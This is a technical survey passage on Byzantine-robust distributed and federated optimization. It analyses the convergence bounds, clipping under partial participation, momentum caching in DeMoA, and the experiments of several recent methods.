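When γ is small enough, the progress made by each step outweighs the last term. The other two terms balance at e = 24cδζ²/p, which is the residual error in their theorem for smooth non-convex losses:

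E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γT) + 24cδζ²/p

Here x̂ is a model picked at random from the run, and Φ₀ is the initial excess loss plus a term for the error of the first gradient estimate. The first part of the bound falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for momentum. The theorem does not assume any bound on σ².

The factor 1/p in the residual comes from the proof, not from the algorithm. With 1,000 examples per worker, batches of 32 and p = 0.032, it raises the residual to 750cδζ². The proof uses the same inequality for both types of round, which introduces a factor of about 3/p. The inequality is unnecessary after exact reports, because the honest mean is then the true gradient and the aggregator's error is at most 4cδζ². Treating the two types of round separately replaces 12cδζ² in the recursion with 4pcδζ², which reduces the residual to 8cδζ².

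Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the theorem states that

E[f(x_T) − f*] ≤ (1 − γμ)^T·Φ₀ + 24cδζ²/μ

with a slightly larger Φ₀ and a step size of at most p/(4μ). The last term should include 1/p according to the paper's own recursion and comparison table. The printed bound is nevertheless correct, because the separate treatment gives 8cδζ²/μ. With identical data, the method converges to the exact minimum at a linear rate. For the example in which Byrd-SAGA needs four billion rounds to halve its error, Byz-VR-MARINA needs about 26,000, assuming identical data, ℓ = L, c = 1 and batches of a single example.

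These results are consistent with the lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms, even though Byz-VR-MARINA does not track which worker sent which report. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that the bound assumes noise with a fixed variance, while here the noise vanishes. The method stores the last aggregate but nothing about individual workers. This helps under partial participation, because a worker that has been absent for a hundred rounds can compute a gradient difference as soon as the server sends it the last two models.

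Gorbunov and colleagues tested Byz-VR-MARINA on logistic regression. With four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, all holding the full dataset, it converged linearly under every attack, including "a little is enough", and none of the baselines matched that rate. When they split the data among the honest workers and added five Byzantine ones, Byz-VR-MARINA did particularly well against the two attacks that hide in gradient noise, but momentum did better against flipped labels and reversed signs.

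### Exact gradients and deep networks

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest choosing p = m/J, so that exact gradients require no more computation on average than batches. Each worker then computes an average of about 3m gradients per round: m for the occasional pass over all the data and 2m for the differences. But a worker with 50,000 examples and batches of 32 must occasionally compute more than 1,500 times as many gradients as one batch requires. All workers have to do this at the same time, and the server waits for the slowest. If the data arrive as an endless stream, workers cannot compute an exact gradient.

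Large datasets also make the guarantee weaker when there are attackers. With identical data and p = m/J, the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient norm of ε is of order

(L + ℓ·√(cδJ²/m³ + J/(m²(n − B))))·F₀/ε²

For 50,000 examples, batches of 32, 50 honest workers and cδ = 0.1, the square root is about 87, compared with about 1 without Byzantine workers. Exact gradients are so rare here that attackers have, on average, more than 1,500 rounds to accumulate small errors before the next correction.

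More basically, variance reduction may not work for deep networks. Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, tested it on image classifiers without Byzantine workers. They mainly used SVRG, which computes an exact gradient once per pass through the data and uses it to correct later stochastic gradients. They estimated that SVRG has to cut the variance to below a third of its original value to be worth the extra computation. On LeNet, a small network with 62,000 parameters, it cut the variance by a factor of two to four. On two modern networks with about 1.5 and 1.7 million parameters, it increased the variance for most of each pass until the first reduction in step size, at epoch 150. The larger network's parameters moved so quickly away from those used to compute the exact gradient that the correction soon became useless.

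Common training techniques such as random cropping and flipping of images, dropout and batch normalisation make matters worse because they change the loss on an example from one evaluation to the next, so two gradients for the same example no longer match. Defazio and Bottou found ways around some of these problems, but SVRG was still slightly slower than plain stochastic gradient descent on the larger networks. They also could not get methods with SARAH-type estimators, like the one in Byz-VR-MARINA, to converge reliably, which they attributed to accumulated error.

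Their experiments measured training speed. Under attack, lower variance also limits what attackers can hide, but a correction that increases the variance does not have this benefit. Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021), in *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, also noted that variance reduction techniques had performed poorly in large-scale deep learning. They proposed keeping several momentum vectors for different clusters of the data, and reported faster training on CIFAR and ImageNet.

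### Double momentum

Two methods from March 2026 avoid exact gradients altogether. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, apply momentum twice. Each worker averages its gradients into v_i as before, then averages the successive values of v_i into a second vector:

u_i ← (1 − α)·u_i + α·v_i

The worker sends a compressed version of the change in u_i. This method, Byz-DM21, needs neither exact gradients nor large batches. In a one-dimensional model, Li and colleagues calculate that the second average cuts the noise variance by up to half, for example from 5.3% to 2.6% of σ² at α = 0.1.

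That comparison overstates the benefit of double momentum, which also averages over a longer period. Single momentum with α = 0.05 also has a noise variance of 2.6%, and its gradients are on average 19 rounds old, compared with 18 for double momentum at α = 0.1. Double momentum has a clearer theoretical advantage when gradients are compressed, because the interaction between compression and gradient noise adds smaller terms to its error bound than to the bound for single momentum.

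Their other method, Byz-VR-DM21, adds the same-batch correction that Karimireddy and colleagues used. To reach a gradient norm of ε, Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds and Byz-VR-DM21 needs 1/ε³, while Byz-VR-MARINA needs only 1/ε². Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the double-momentum methods also lose the linear rate, because their noise never vanishes at a fixed α. Both have a residual error of 32κζ² on non-convex losses. Li and colleagues present the absence of a factor 1/p in this error as an improvement on Byz-VR-MARINA, but it improves only on the published bound.

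In their logistic regression tests with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, both double-momentum methods converged quickly under four attacks, while the loss of Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated considerably. Part of this difference may be due to compression, because the double-momentum methods sent the largest tenth of the coordinates and Byz-VR-MARINA sent a random tenth, in line with what each theory permits.

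Also in March 2026, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues combined single momentum with steps of fixed length in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*. The server divides the aggregated vector by its norm, so the model moves by exactly γ in each round. The noise terms in their bound on the gradient norm fall as 1/T^(1/4), leaving a residual proportional to ζ. They introduced the fixed length to handle losses whose curvature grows with the gradient, but it would also limit how far a Byzantine majority could move the model in one round. Their proof assumes an honest majority throughout and does not use this limit.

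All the momentum methods assume that every worker computes a gradient in every round. When the server samples workers, a worker's momentum dates from the last round it took part in. Later work addresses this by caching momentum on the server. Using gradient differences avoids stale momentum, but it gives no protection when most of the sampled workers are Byzantine unless the server also clips the differences.

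## Clipping gradient differences: Byz-VR-MARINA-PP

When the model barely moves between two rounds, an honest gradient difference is short, so the server can detect reports that are too long to be honest. Malinovsky and colleagues use this in Byz-VR-MARINA-PP (PP stands for partial participation), which extends Byz-VR-MARINA by sampling workers at random and limiting the length of each reported difference. Attackers who hold a majority in a round can still choose the direction of the change, but the limit bounds its size. The guarantee holds even if the server samples only one worker in most rounds.

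### The algorithm, line by line

The server keeps a model x_t and an estimate g_t of the full gradient. It has two sample sizes, a small one, C, and a large one, Ĉ. A round runs as follows:

1. The server tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. On tails it draws C workers at random. On heads it draws Ĉ.
3. It sends out g_t and the result of the toss.
4. The server and the sampled workers compute the new model, x_{t+1} = x_t − γg_t, and a clipping limit λ = a·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖. The constant a is the clipping multiplier.
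5. On heads (a large round), honest workers report exact gradients and the server aggregates them robustly into g_{t+1}, as in Byz-VR-MARINA.
6. On tails (a small round), honest workers report batch gradient differences, also as in Byz-VR-MARINA. The server clips every report to length λ, applies the robust aggregator, and adds the output to g_t.

Clipping shortens a vector without turning it:

clip_λ(v) = min{1, λ/‖v‖}·v

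The server has to do the clipping, since Byzantine workers would ignore an instruction to clip. It does not clip in large rounds.

A round involves (1 − p)C + pĈ workers on average. With p = C/n, this is less than 2C, even if every large round includes all n workers. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved Simultaneously*, the poster by Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues for the 2024 conference version, recommends setting p to the smaller of C/n and m/J, where m is the batch size and J is the number of examples per worker.

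If the loss on every example is ℓ-smooth, an honest difference is never longer than ℓ·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖, so a multiplier of a = ℓ leaves every honest report unchanged. Workers may, however, compress their reports to save bandwidth, for example by sending a random 1% of the coordinates multiplied by 100. The compressed report is correct on average but can be up to 100 times longer. In one theorem, Malinovsky and colleagues raise the limit by the same factor, which also allows attackers' reports to be 100 times longer after clipping. In their other theorem, the multiplier stays at 2ℓ and the server sometimes clips honest reports. The true difference is then at most half the limit, so clipping only affects reports that are far from their mean, and it raises their mean squared error at most tenfold.

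### When every sampled worker is Byzantine

Suppose all C workers in a small round are attackers. The true gradient changes by at most ℓ·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ in that round. Each clipped report has length at most a·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖, and the aggregator returns a vector at most F times as long as its longest input, where F is a constant that depends on the rule. The error of the gradient estimate therefore grows by at most

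(ℓ + aF)·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖

For example, a model with a single parameter x and loss x²/2 has gradient x, so ℓ = 1. If γ = 0.1, a = 2, and the model is at 10 with a correct gradient estimate of 10, the server moves the model to 9. This step has length 1, so the limit is 2. Honest workers would report a gradient difference of 9 − 10 = −1, but four Byzantine workers each report one million.

| | Honest sample | All Byzantine, with clipping | All Byzantine, no clipping |
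|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated difference | −1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| New gradient estimate (the true gradient is 9) | 9 | 12 | 1,000,010 |
| Next model | 8.1 | 7.8 | −99,992 |

With clipping, the attackers have shifted the estimate by 3, the largest error the bound allows, and the next model by 0.3.

The error of 3 persists through the next small round, even if every sampled worker is honest. The model moves from 9 to 7.8, honest workers report a change of −1.2, and the estimate falls to 10.8, which is still 3 too high. With only small rounds, the estimate would reach zero at x = −3 and training would stop there. A large round, which happens once every 1/p rounds on average, removes the error because it replaces the estimate instead of adding to it.

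Tying the limit to the step matters most near the optimum. If the model is at 0.01, every number in the clipped column is a thousand times smaller, and the attackers can add an error of only 0.003. A fixed limit of 2 would let them add 2 to an estimate of about 0.01. Tying the limit to the step also restricts how fast the steps can grow over a run of bad rounds. Each bad round can lengthen the step by a factor of at most 1 + aFγ, here 1.2, so ten in a row could make the steps about six times longer.

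For Krum and the geometric median, F is 1. For the coordinate-wise median, F = √2 is enough for any number of parameters d. In each coordinate, at least half the inputs are at least as far from zero as the median, so the squared length of the median is at most twice the average squared length of the inputs. Malinovsky and colleagues give F = √d, which is far too cautious and would be a serious handicap for a large model.

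### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems depend on p_G, the chance that a small round is good, meaning that the aggregator's guarantee covers its sample. With 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and samples of four, p_G is 75.1%. The error added in a good round comes from gradient noise and differences between workers, while the attackers choose the error added in a bad round. With clipping, both errors are proportional to the length of the last step, so the proof can treat them the same way, weighting them by p_G and 1 − p_G.

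For smooth non-convex losses, uncompressed reports and a = ℓ, with all n workers in the large rounds, the bound is

E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γ(T + 1)) + about 24cδζ²/p

The model x̂ and the constant Φ₀ are defined as in Gorbunov and colleagues' bound for full participation, and the residual error is the same. With a = 2ℓ and compression, the numerical factor doubles to 48, and the poster gives the bound in this form.

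Sampling affects the step size, which must satisfy γ ≤ 1/(ℓ(1 + √A)). Without compression,

A = (4h/p)·(2/((1 − δ)C) + 32cδ/p) + 8(1 − p_G)(2 + F²)/p²

where h is p_G times the average honest share of a good sample, divided by 1 − δ. The first part comes from good rounds and the second from bad ones. Both contain 1/p² because errors can pile up for about 1/p rounds before a large round clears them.

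In the system of 20, with C = 4, p = 0.2 and c = F = 1, h is 0.85 and A is about 837, so γ can be at most 1/(29.9ℓ). Without bad rounds, the limit would be 1/(27.2ℓ). A quarter of the small rounds are bad, but they reduce the largest permitted step by only 9%. The choice of F can matter much more. For a model with 10,000 parameters and the coordinate-wise median, F = √d would lower the limit to 1/(707ℓ), while F = √2 gives 1/(31ℓ).

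Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, with a slightly smaller step size, the excess loss satisfies

E[f(x_T) − f*] ≤ (1 − ρ)^T·Φ₀ + about 24cδζ²γ/(pρ), with ρ = min{γμ, p/4}

γμ is usually the smaller of the two, which makes the residual 24cδζ²/(pμ). With the same 20 workers and ℓ = 10μ, the part that shrinks halves about every 290 rounds.

If all honest workers hold the same data, ζ and the residual error are both zero. Training then converges to the exact minimum at a linear rate under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and the squared gradient falls as 1/T on other smooth losses. In large rounds, the honest workers all report the same gradient, so a robust aggregator returns the true gradient. In small rounds, all errors, including those the attackers cause, shrink as the steps get smaller. Neither FedRo nor Data and Diggavi's method eliminates the residual error in this setting when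 workers use random batches.

In an appendix, Malinovsky and colleagues also allow the workers' disagreement to grow with the gradient, an assumption that suits models large enough to fit all the data. The extra disagreement may be at most a constant times ‖∇f(x)‖², and that constant must be below about p/(96cδ). With p = 0.01 and cδ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.001, so the extension allows very little extra disagreement.

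### Is sampling cheaper?

Malinovsky and colleagues show that sampling can save work compared with running Byz-VR-MARINA on every worker. They consider samples large enough that p_G = 1, so even a sample containing every Byzantine worker stays within the aggregator's tolerance. If cδ is also at least p/C, the term with 32cδ dominates A. That term is the same with or without sampling, so both versions need about the same number of rounds, but the version with sampling contacts far fewer workers per round.

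The saving does not depend much on p_G = 1. In the 20-worker system, full participation with the same p = 0.2 allows a step of 1/(29.3ℓ), only slightly larger than the 1/(29.9ℓ) for samples of four. If the data are identical, ℓ = L = 1, the starting loss is 10 above the minimum, and the target is a squared gradient norm of 0.01, the sampled version needs about 60,000 rounds and 430,000 reports, while the full version needs about 59,000 rounds and 1.2 million reports.

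A simpler method is ordinary robust gradient descent, in which every worker sends an exact gradient in every round. By the bound in the first section, it needs 2LF₀/ε rounds, which in this example means 2,000 rounds and 40,000 reports. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP's 60,000 rounds include about 12,000 large ones, so by these bounds it needs six times as many large rounds as gradient descent needs in total, plus 48,000 small ones. Choosing a smaller p would leave the number of large rounds about the same, because the total number of rounds grows as 1/p. The theorem guarantees fewer large rounds than gradient descent needs only if 128cδ is below one, which with c = 1 means that fewer than 0.8% of the workers can be Byzantine.

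This compares worst-case bounds with loose constants. Even so, unless attackers are very rare, the case for sampling workers with this method depends on experiments.

### Large rounds and the factor 1/p

In their paper on FedRo, Allouah and colleagues object that the analysis relies on all workers taking part with probability p, and that the residual is larger than necessary by a factor of 1/p. To keep the number of gradient computations comparable with FedRo's, p has to be of the order of one over the number of examples per worker, so the residual could be very large when workers have a lot of data.

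On the first point, Malinovsky and colleagues say in a footnote that a large round needs only B/δ workers or more, where δ is now the share of Byzantine workers that the aggregator tolerates, which may be higher than the true share. In a sample of that size, the Byzantine share cannot exceed δ. If δ equals the true share, however, B/δ equals n and the round still needs every worker. With an aggregator that tolerates 45%, a large round needs at least 12 workers in the system of 20, and more than 222,000 in a population of a million with 100,000 attackers.

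A random sample of a few hundred from that population would almost never have a Byzantine majority, but the proof has to rule one out entirely. Reports in large rounds are unclipped, so a single large round with a Byzantine majority could move the model any distance, and the expected error would no longer be finite.

Large rounds that leave anyone out also introduce an error that the original theorem omitted. The exact gradients of a sample of honest workers do not average to ∇f(x) when their data differ. Suppose there are no attackers and each large round contains one worker. Setting δ close to zero would then bring the original error bound arbitrarily close to zero, even though the server would be following one worker's data at a time. Grigorii Malinovskii's 2026 thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, corrects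 this by including the condition on Ĉ in the theorems and adding a term to the residual whenever Ĉ is below n. For uncompressed reports, the new term is at least 2ζ²/p and does not shrink as attackers become rarer.

The added term is very pessimistic. If a large round includes nine of the 15 honest workers, the expected squared error of their mean gradient is at most 0.048ζ², and this error falls to zero as the sample approaches all 15. But judging by the published proofs, Allouah and colleagues are right in substance. In those proofs, a residual proportional to δ requires occasional rounds with every worker, which is feasible for a cluster of servers but not for a population of phones.

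Their second objection is right about the published bound, but the factor 1/p comes from the proof, as it does with full participation. The shorter argument given earlier still works with sampling if every worker takes part in the large rounds. Clipping keeps the error added in a small round proportional to the step length, even when attackers are in the majority, so the residual is again 8cδζ².

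For workers with 1,000 examples, p = 0.001, δ = 10% and c = 1, the published residual is 2,400ζ² and the shorter argument gives 0.8ζ². For the same δ and 500 rounds, Allouah and colleagues' bound for FedRo is above 2,700ζ² at the smallest permitted sample, so even the published residual is no worse in this case. The thesis also responds to them that methods needing an honest majority have some chance of failing in each round, and that these chances add up over a long run.

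### Two variants from the thesis

Malinovskii's thesis proposes a simpler version, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP+, which takes a plain average of the clipped differences in small rounds and keeps the robust aggregator for large ones, because a small sample from a mostly honest population usually contains no attackers. If 1% of workers are Byzantine and C = 5, 95% of samples are entirely honest, and a robust rule would only add bias to them. In the remaining samples, clipping limits the damage. The method is less attractive in the system of 20 workers, where only 28% of samples of four contain no attackers.

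According to the thesis, this version permits larger steps when C is small, and its residual is smaller by a factor of 1/p "when C=M", where M is the whole population. The C in that condition is presumably the large sample Ĉ, since the residual comes from the large rounds. The shorter argument above gives the same improvement without changing the aggregator.

The other variant is for workers that cannot compute an exact gradient, because they have too much data or because the data keep arriving. In large rounds they use a big batch of m′ examples instead. If the variance of single-example gradients is at most σ², this adds a residual proportional to

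(cδ + (1 − δ)/n)·σ²/m′

when every worker takes part in the large rounds. Gradient noise, which the original method eliminates, is back, though a larger batch reduces it.

### Tests with the shift-back attack

Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the rounds in which Byzantine workers hold a majority. In those rounds, each Byzantine worker sends x_t − x_0, the current model minus the starting model, to pull the model back to x_0. In all other rounds the Byzantine workers behave honestly, so a server looking for suspicious workers would find nothing. The paper prints the vector as x_0 − x_t, but the sign must be reversed because the server subtracts what it receives.

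The first test was logistic regression on a9a, a standard dataset for binary classification, with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers. Every worker had the full dataset, so ζ was zero. The server sampled four of the 20 workers each round and used the coordinate-wise median after bucketing in pairs. With clipping, the loss converged linearly to its minimum. Without clipping, the model stayed near its starting point. Attackers have a strict majority in 3.2% of such samples, and these rounds were frequent enough to undo the progress made between them.

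In the same setup, sampling four workers with clipping converged faster than using all 20 for a given amount of computation. Sampling therefore reduced the computation needed in practice, a benefit not reflected in the worst-case constants. Clipping multipliers of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 all gave linear convergence in this setup, though a poor choice slowed it down.

The test isolates the effect of clipping well but provides little evidence about the aggregator. Bucketing turns four reports into two averages, and if the median of two numbers is their midpoint, the result is the plain average of all four. That is harmless here only because the attackers behave honestly whenever they lack a majority. The test would be harder with an attacker that was active in every round, or with workers that had different data, since the disputed residual is zero when their data are identical.

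The second group of tests trained neural networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, again with 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, but with different data on each worker. The server used the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, both with bucketing. The attackers used shift-back, "a little is enough", label flipping and bit flipping. Without clipping, neither aggregator withstood shift-back. Against the other attacks, clipping did as well as no clipping or better, so it did not appear to distort honest reports enough to do harm.

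However, Malinovsky and colleagues did not train these networks with Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. They used worker momentum instead of variance reduction, citing Defazio and Bottou's finding that variance reduction works poorly for deep networks. Their proofs do not cover training with worker momentum.

### Clipping momentum without a proof

The switch uses a recipe that applies to any robust method in which workers report vectors g_i and the server aggregates them. The server keeps its previous direction g_{t−1}, clips each report's deviation from it, and aggregates the deviations:

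g_t = g_{t−1} + Agg(clip_λ(g_i − g_{t−1})), with λ = a·‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

Malinovsky and colleagues call this a heuristic and list a proof for momentum among the open problems. The bound on a single bad round still holds, because the clipped deviations are at most a times the length of the last step. The other half of the argument does not carry over, because it relies on honest gradient differences shrinking with the step. An honest worker's momentum differs from g_{t−1} because of gradient noise and the worker's own data, and these differences remain when the steps become short. Near the optimum, the server may therefore clip most of the honest reports.

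The heuristic also has no large rounds to clear out errors. In principle it needs them less, because each report contains a full gradient estimate rather than a change, so honest workers can correct a wrong direction. Whether they succeed depends on the multiplier a. For example, with the loss x²/2 again, γ = 0.1 and honest workers reporting plain gradients, the model is at 10 when one all-Byzantine round pushes the estimate up as far as the limit allows. Every later round is honest. With a = 2, the estimate is exactly right again after four rounds. With a = 1, the server can reduce the estimate by at most 10% per round, so the model passes the minimum at 0, slows down as the estimate shrinks, and comes to rest at −2.

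In one dimension, any multiplier below 1/γ prevents the direction from ever changing sign. In models with many parameters, the direction can turn gradually, but a tight limit still slows the turn. Malinovsky and colleagues tuned a over 0.1, 1 and 10, and γ over 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With a = 1, γ = 0.01 and an aggregator with F = 1, for example, the direction can change by at most 1% of its length per round. Later experiments on DeMoA, a method with cached momentum, tested the heuristic further.

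In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) studied servers that clip gradients before robust aggregation, without sampling workers. A fixed clipping limit made training more robust to some attacks but was useless or even harmful against others. Their Adaptive Robust Clipping instead adjusts the limit during training. It preserves the aggregator's theoretical guarantees and improves the long-run error bound if the model starts from a good point. In experiments, it helped most when workers had very different data and there were many attackers.

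Malinovsky and colleagues' limit is also adaptive, but it depends on the server's own last step, which makes it useful under sampling. If the server instead calculated the limit from the lengths of the reports it had just received, a Byzantine majority could raise it by sending long vectors.

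## Reusing absent workers' momentum: DeMoA

Clipping limits what a Byzantine majority can do in one round. A server can also keep such a majority from reaching the aggregator by storing the last vector each worker sent. In the system of 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, a sample of four may consist entirely of attackers. If the server combines their four reports with the stored vectors from the other 16 workers, only five of the aggregator's 20 inputs are Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues call this delayed momentum aggregation, and their algorithm for it is DeMoA.

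### From MIFA to DeMoA

The idea of storing reports comes from work on unreliable devices, not attackers. *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deals with training on phones that drop out at unpredictable times. In its algorithm, MIFA, the server keeps the latest update from each device and averages all n of them, fresh or old, in every round. The server never waits for a missing device, and the model does not drift towards the data of the devices that are online most often, as it would if the server averaged only the updates that arrived.

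For strongly convex losses and honest devices, the leading term of MIFA's error after T rounds is of order

(τ̄ + 1)·σ²/(μnHT)

where τ̄ is the average number of rounds since a device last took part. If each device joins with probability q, τ̄ + 1 is about 1/q, so the error depends on qnHT, the total number of gradients that the devices compute. Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. In a long enough run, then, old updates cost nothing beyond the gradients that absent devices did not compute.

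MIFA takes a plain average, so one Byzantine device can control the result. DeMoA uses a robust aggregator instead and stores worker momentum, which leaves attackers less gradient noise to hide in. Each round has four steps:

1. The server selects each worker independently with probability q and sends the selected workers the current model x.
2. Each selected honest worker computes a stochastic gradient g_i at x, updates its momentum to (1 − αq)·v_i + α·g_i, and sends the result, which replaces v_i on the server.
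3. For every worker it did not select, the server shrinks the stored vector v_i to (1 − αq)·v_i.
4. The server applies the robust aggregator to all n vectors and moves the model to x − γ·A(v_1, …, v_n).

All workers take part in the first round and send plain gradients, so the server has a vector for each worker from the start. After that, DeMoA needs no more communication than any other method with the same participation rate.

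A Byzantine worker controls only its own slot, so the aggregator never receives more than B Byzantine vectors. The server can therefore set the tolerance to B. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the lowest possible κ is then 0.125, the same as under full participation. For FedRo, it is 2.75 when the server samples 26 workers per round.

### Why stored vectors shrink

Otsuka and colleagues presented an earlier version with a simpler rule at a workshop in 2025. Each selected worker computed (1 − α)·v_i + α·g_i, and the server left all other stored vectors unchanged. With α = 1, this rule is the same as MIFA's memory.

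Both rules give the same new vector on average, (1 − αq)·v_i + αq·∇f_i, where ∇f_i is the worker's true gradient. They differ in how much the result depends on whether the server happens to select the worker. Let r be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The new vector then deviates from its average by

- α·r·(g_i − ∇f_i) + α·(r − q)·∇f_i in DeMoA
- α·r·(g_i − ∇f_i) + α·(r − q)·(∇f_i − v_i) under the simpler rule

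The part with g_i is gradient noise, with variance at most α²qσ² in both cases. Since r has variance q(1 − q), random selection adds variance α²q(1 − q)·‖∇f_i‖² in DeMoA and α²q(1 − q)·‖∇f_i − v_i‖² under the simpler rule.

Suppose α = 0.5, q = 0.2, the stored value is 2, and the gradient has since fallen to 0.5. In DeMoA, the new value is 2.05 if the server selects the worker and 1.8 if it does not. Under the simpler rule, the new value is 1.25 if the server selects the worker and 2 if it does not. Both rules give an average of 1.85, but the variance is 0.01 in DeMoA and 0.09 under the simpler rule.

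The simpler rule is noisier than DeMoA only if the stored vector v_i is further from the current gradient ∇f_i than the zero vector is. That is likely late in training, when gradients have become small but an old stored vector may still be long. If the stored value in the example were 0.6 instead of 2, the simpler rule would have a variance of only 0.0004, against 0.01 for DeMoA. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the simpler rule is always noisier, by α²q(1 − q)·‖v_i‖², because they drop the cross term when expanding ‖∇f_i − v_i‖².

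In the extreme case of a constant gradient without noise, the simpler rule stores the gradient exactly, while DeMoA's vectors keep fluctuating. A worker that the server has just selected has a vector that is too long, and a worker that has been absent for some time has one that is too short. The long-run variance is

α(1 − q)/(2 − αq) · ‖∇f_i‖²

which is about half the squared gradient when α = 1 and participation is low. Attackers can hide in this spread as they can hide in gradient noise, so it limits how many of them the theorem can allow.

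Shrinking also handles workers that leave for good, because their vectors fade to zero. The simpler rule would keep using their last momentum until the end of training. The paper's experiments don't include any method that uses the simpler rule, so they don't directly test how much shrinking helps.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers smooth non-convex losses and lets the disagreement among honest workers grow with the gradient:

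(1/(n − B)) · Σ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + ω²·‖∇f(x)‖²

Write F₀ for f(x_0) − f* and S for LF₀ + σ²/(n − B) + cδ(σ² + ζ²). Up to constant factors, the average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over T rounds is at most the sum of four terms:

| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| cδζ² | Byzantine workers and differences in data |
| √(S·(σ² + (1 − q)ζ²)/(q(n − B)T)) | Gradient noise and random participation of honest workers |
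| √(S·cδσ²/(qT)) | Byzantine workers hiding in gradient noise |
| max{1, Λ}·S/(qT) | Distance still to travel from the starting model |

Λ is a constant that grows with δ and limits the step size. The last three terms depend on qT, the average number of times each worker takes part. At 10% participation, training needs about ten times as many rounds as at full participation to make these terms equally small.

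The residual error cδζ² does not contain q, so it stays the same however low participation falls. The appendix gives it as 60cδζ², but some numerical factors change from one line of the proof to the next, so only the order is reliable. Unlike FedRo's theorem, this one bounds the expected gradient over all runs, including those in which attackers dominate some samples.

The workshop version had a residual of order cδζ²/q, and its abstract reported matching lower bounds for partial participation. However, the server can avoid the factor 1/q in long runs by freezing the model until every worker has reported on it, then aggregating all the reports as under full participation. This is slow, taking about 37 rounds per step on average with 25 workers and q = 0.1, but it leaves the same residual as full participation. The 2026 version no longer has the factor 1/q and claims only to match the lower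 bounds for full participation.

A corollary covers overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every worker's data. It assumes ζ = 0 but allows ω to be positive, so honest gradients can differ during training but must all be zero wherever the average gradient is zero. The residual then disappears, and the expected squared gradient falls to zero even with Byzantine workers and noisy gradients.

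However, the corollary requires δ to be below 1/(60cω²), and ω can be large. If ten equal groups of honest workers have gradients of the same length at right angles to one another, ω² is 9. With c = 10, the corollary then allows only 0.02% of the workers to be Byzantine. No algorithm can guarantee convergence under this assumption unless δ is below 1/(2 + ω²), which is 9% in this example. DeMoA still allows a much larger ω² than the comparable extension of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. For cδ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.17 for DeMoA, compared with about 0.001 for the extension when one round in a hundred is large.

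### How many attackers the theorem allows

Even with ω = 0, the theorem restricts the adversarial fraction. The full condition, in addition to δ < ½, is

δ < 1/(60c·(ω² + α(1 − q)))

Otsuka and colleagues discuss the case ω = 0, c = 10 and α = 1, where the limit on the Byzantine fraction is 1/(600(1 − q)). They call this limit mild because it does not go to zero as participation falls. But it is 0.19% at 10% participation and approaches 0.17% at very low participation, so a system needs almost 600 workers for the theorem to cover even one attacker. In their experiments, 20% of the workers are Byzantine, more than a hundred times the limit.

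Much of this gap comes from loose inequalities in the proof. With identical data, exact gradients that change slowly, α = 1 and low participation, the variance of the honest vectors is about half of ‖∇f‖². The average squared distance between two of them is therefore about ‖∇f‖², and the aggregator's squared error is at most cδ‖∇f‖². The server makes progress as long as this error is smaller than ‖∇f‖², which for c = 10 means δ below 10%.

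Reducing α loosens the condition, because averaging over more participations makes the honest vectors more similar in length. It also makes the vectors older, since the average age of the gradients in a stored vector, weighted by their contribution, is about 1/(αq) rounds. The table uses ω = 0 and c = 10.

| α | Highest δ at q = 0.5 | Highest δ at q = 0.1 | Average gradient age at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
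| 1 | 0.33% | 0.19% | 9 rounds |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 99 rounds |
| 0.01 | 33% | 18.5% | 999 rounds |

The theorem in fact ties α to the step size, setting it to about 9.5Lγ/q, and requires steps small enough that α is at most 1/Λ. For ω = 0,

Λ = (1 − q)·(20/(n − B) + 60cδ)

Any α that small satisfies the condition on δ. The theorem therefore covers 20% Byzantine workers if ω = 0 and the aggregator can handle them, but only with very small steps. For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, q = 0.1 and c = 10, Λ is 109. That limits α to 0.009 and γ to about 1/(10,000L), and the gradients in use are on average almost 1,100 rounds old. Long runs use small steps anyway, since the best step size in the theorem falls as 1/√T. But if ω is positive, the limit of 1/(60cω²) remains no matter how small α is.

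The experiments do not use such a small α. The paper lists a momentum parameter of 0.9. If this is the weight of the newest gradient, as α is in the algorithm, the limit is 0.2% for q = 0.1. If it is instead the weight of the old average, as in many programs, α is 0.1 and the limit is 1.9%. Both limits assume c = 10, which is generous for centered clipping, the aggregator in the main experiments. Its robustness proof has c = 4,000 and only covers δ up to 0.1. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results with 20% Byzantine workers, although they are still evidence for the algorithm.

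### Experiments with 25 workers

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, and the participation rate was 0.5 or 0.1. The attacks were "a little is enough", "fall of empires", bit flipping, label flipping and mimic. The aggregators were centered clipping, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, with bucketing in pairs when data differed across workers. DeMoA competed with three other methods:

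- federated averaging with a robust aggregator and no momentum
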